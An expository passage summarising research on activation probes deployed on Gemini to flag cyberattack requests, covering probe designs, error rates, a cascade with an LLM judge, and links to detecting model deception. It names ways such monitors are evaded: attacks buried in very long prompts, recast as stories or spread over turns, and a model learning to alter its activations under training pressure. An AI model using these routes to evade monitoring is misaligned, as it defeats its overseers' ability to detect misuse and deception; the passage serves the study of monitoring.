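In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe such monitors, which they trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. They compared probes using a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

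A simple linear probe had a weighted error of 6.18% and missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. It averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt, so a 30-token request in a 900,000-token prompt carries only 1/30,000 of the weight. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that passes each token's activations through a small MLP, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as its score. This probe missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and had a weighted error of 2.64%, although it was trained only on short prompts.

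They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also had an AI system, AlphaEvolve, search for better designs, and one of its designs did about as well as the selected probe. Selecting a probe this way is normal engineering for a monitor, provided the final score comes from new data. It would be a problem for a test of knowledge, because a nonlinear probe picked from hundreds of candidates can fit many more rules than a single linear one, so its success would be correspondingly weaker evidence about the model.

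Kramár and colleagues also compared their selected probe with an input-only baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked to judge the text of the prompts, had a weighted error of 2.04%, lower than the probe's. A text classifier that matches a probe undermines the claim that the probe reveals what the model knows, but Kramár and colleagues treated Gemini as a competing method, one that cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. They got their best results by using the probe for the clear cases and Gemini for the 8% where the probe was uncertain. This combination had a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

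A monitor can still fail badly on cases unlike its training data. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model rewrote as part of a story, and 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe's score uninformative, because the model may learn to change its activations without changing its behaviour.

Building a deception monitor sometimes requires evidence about what the model knows. Security experts could label many of the attacks in Kramár and colleagues' work, so the probes could learn from those labels to recognise attacks. If nobody can recognise a certain kind of deception, nobody can label examples of it, and a probe can detect it only if the model represents it in a way the probe has learned to detect from other cases. An overseer who only wants to monitor for such deception therefore needs the same evidence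 as one who wants to test what the model knows.
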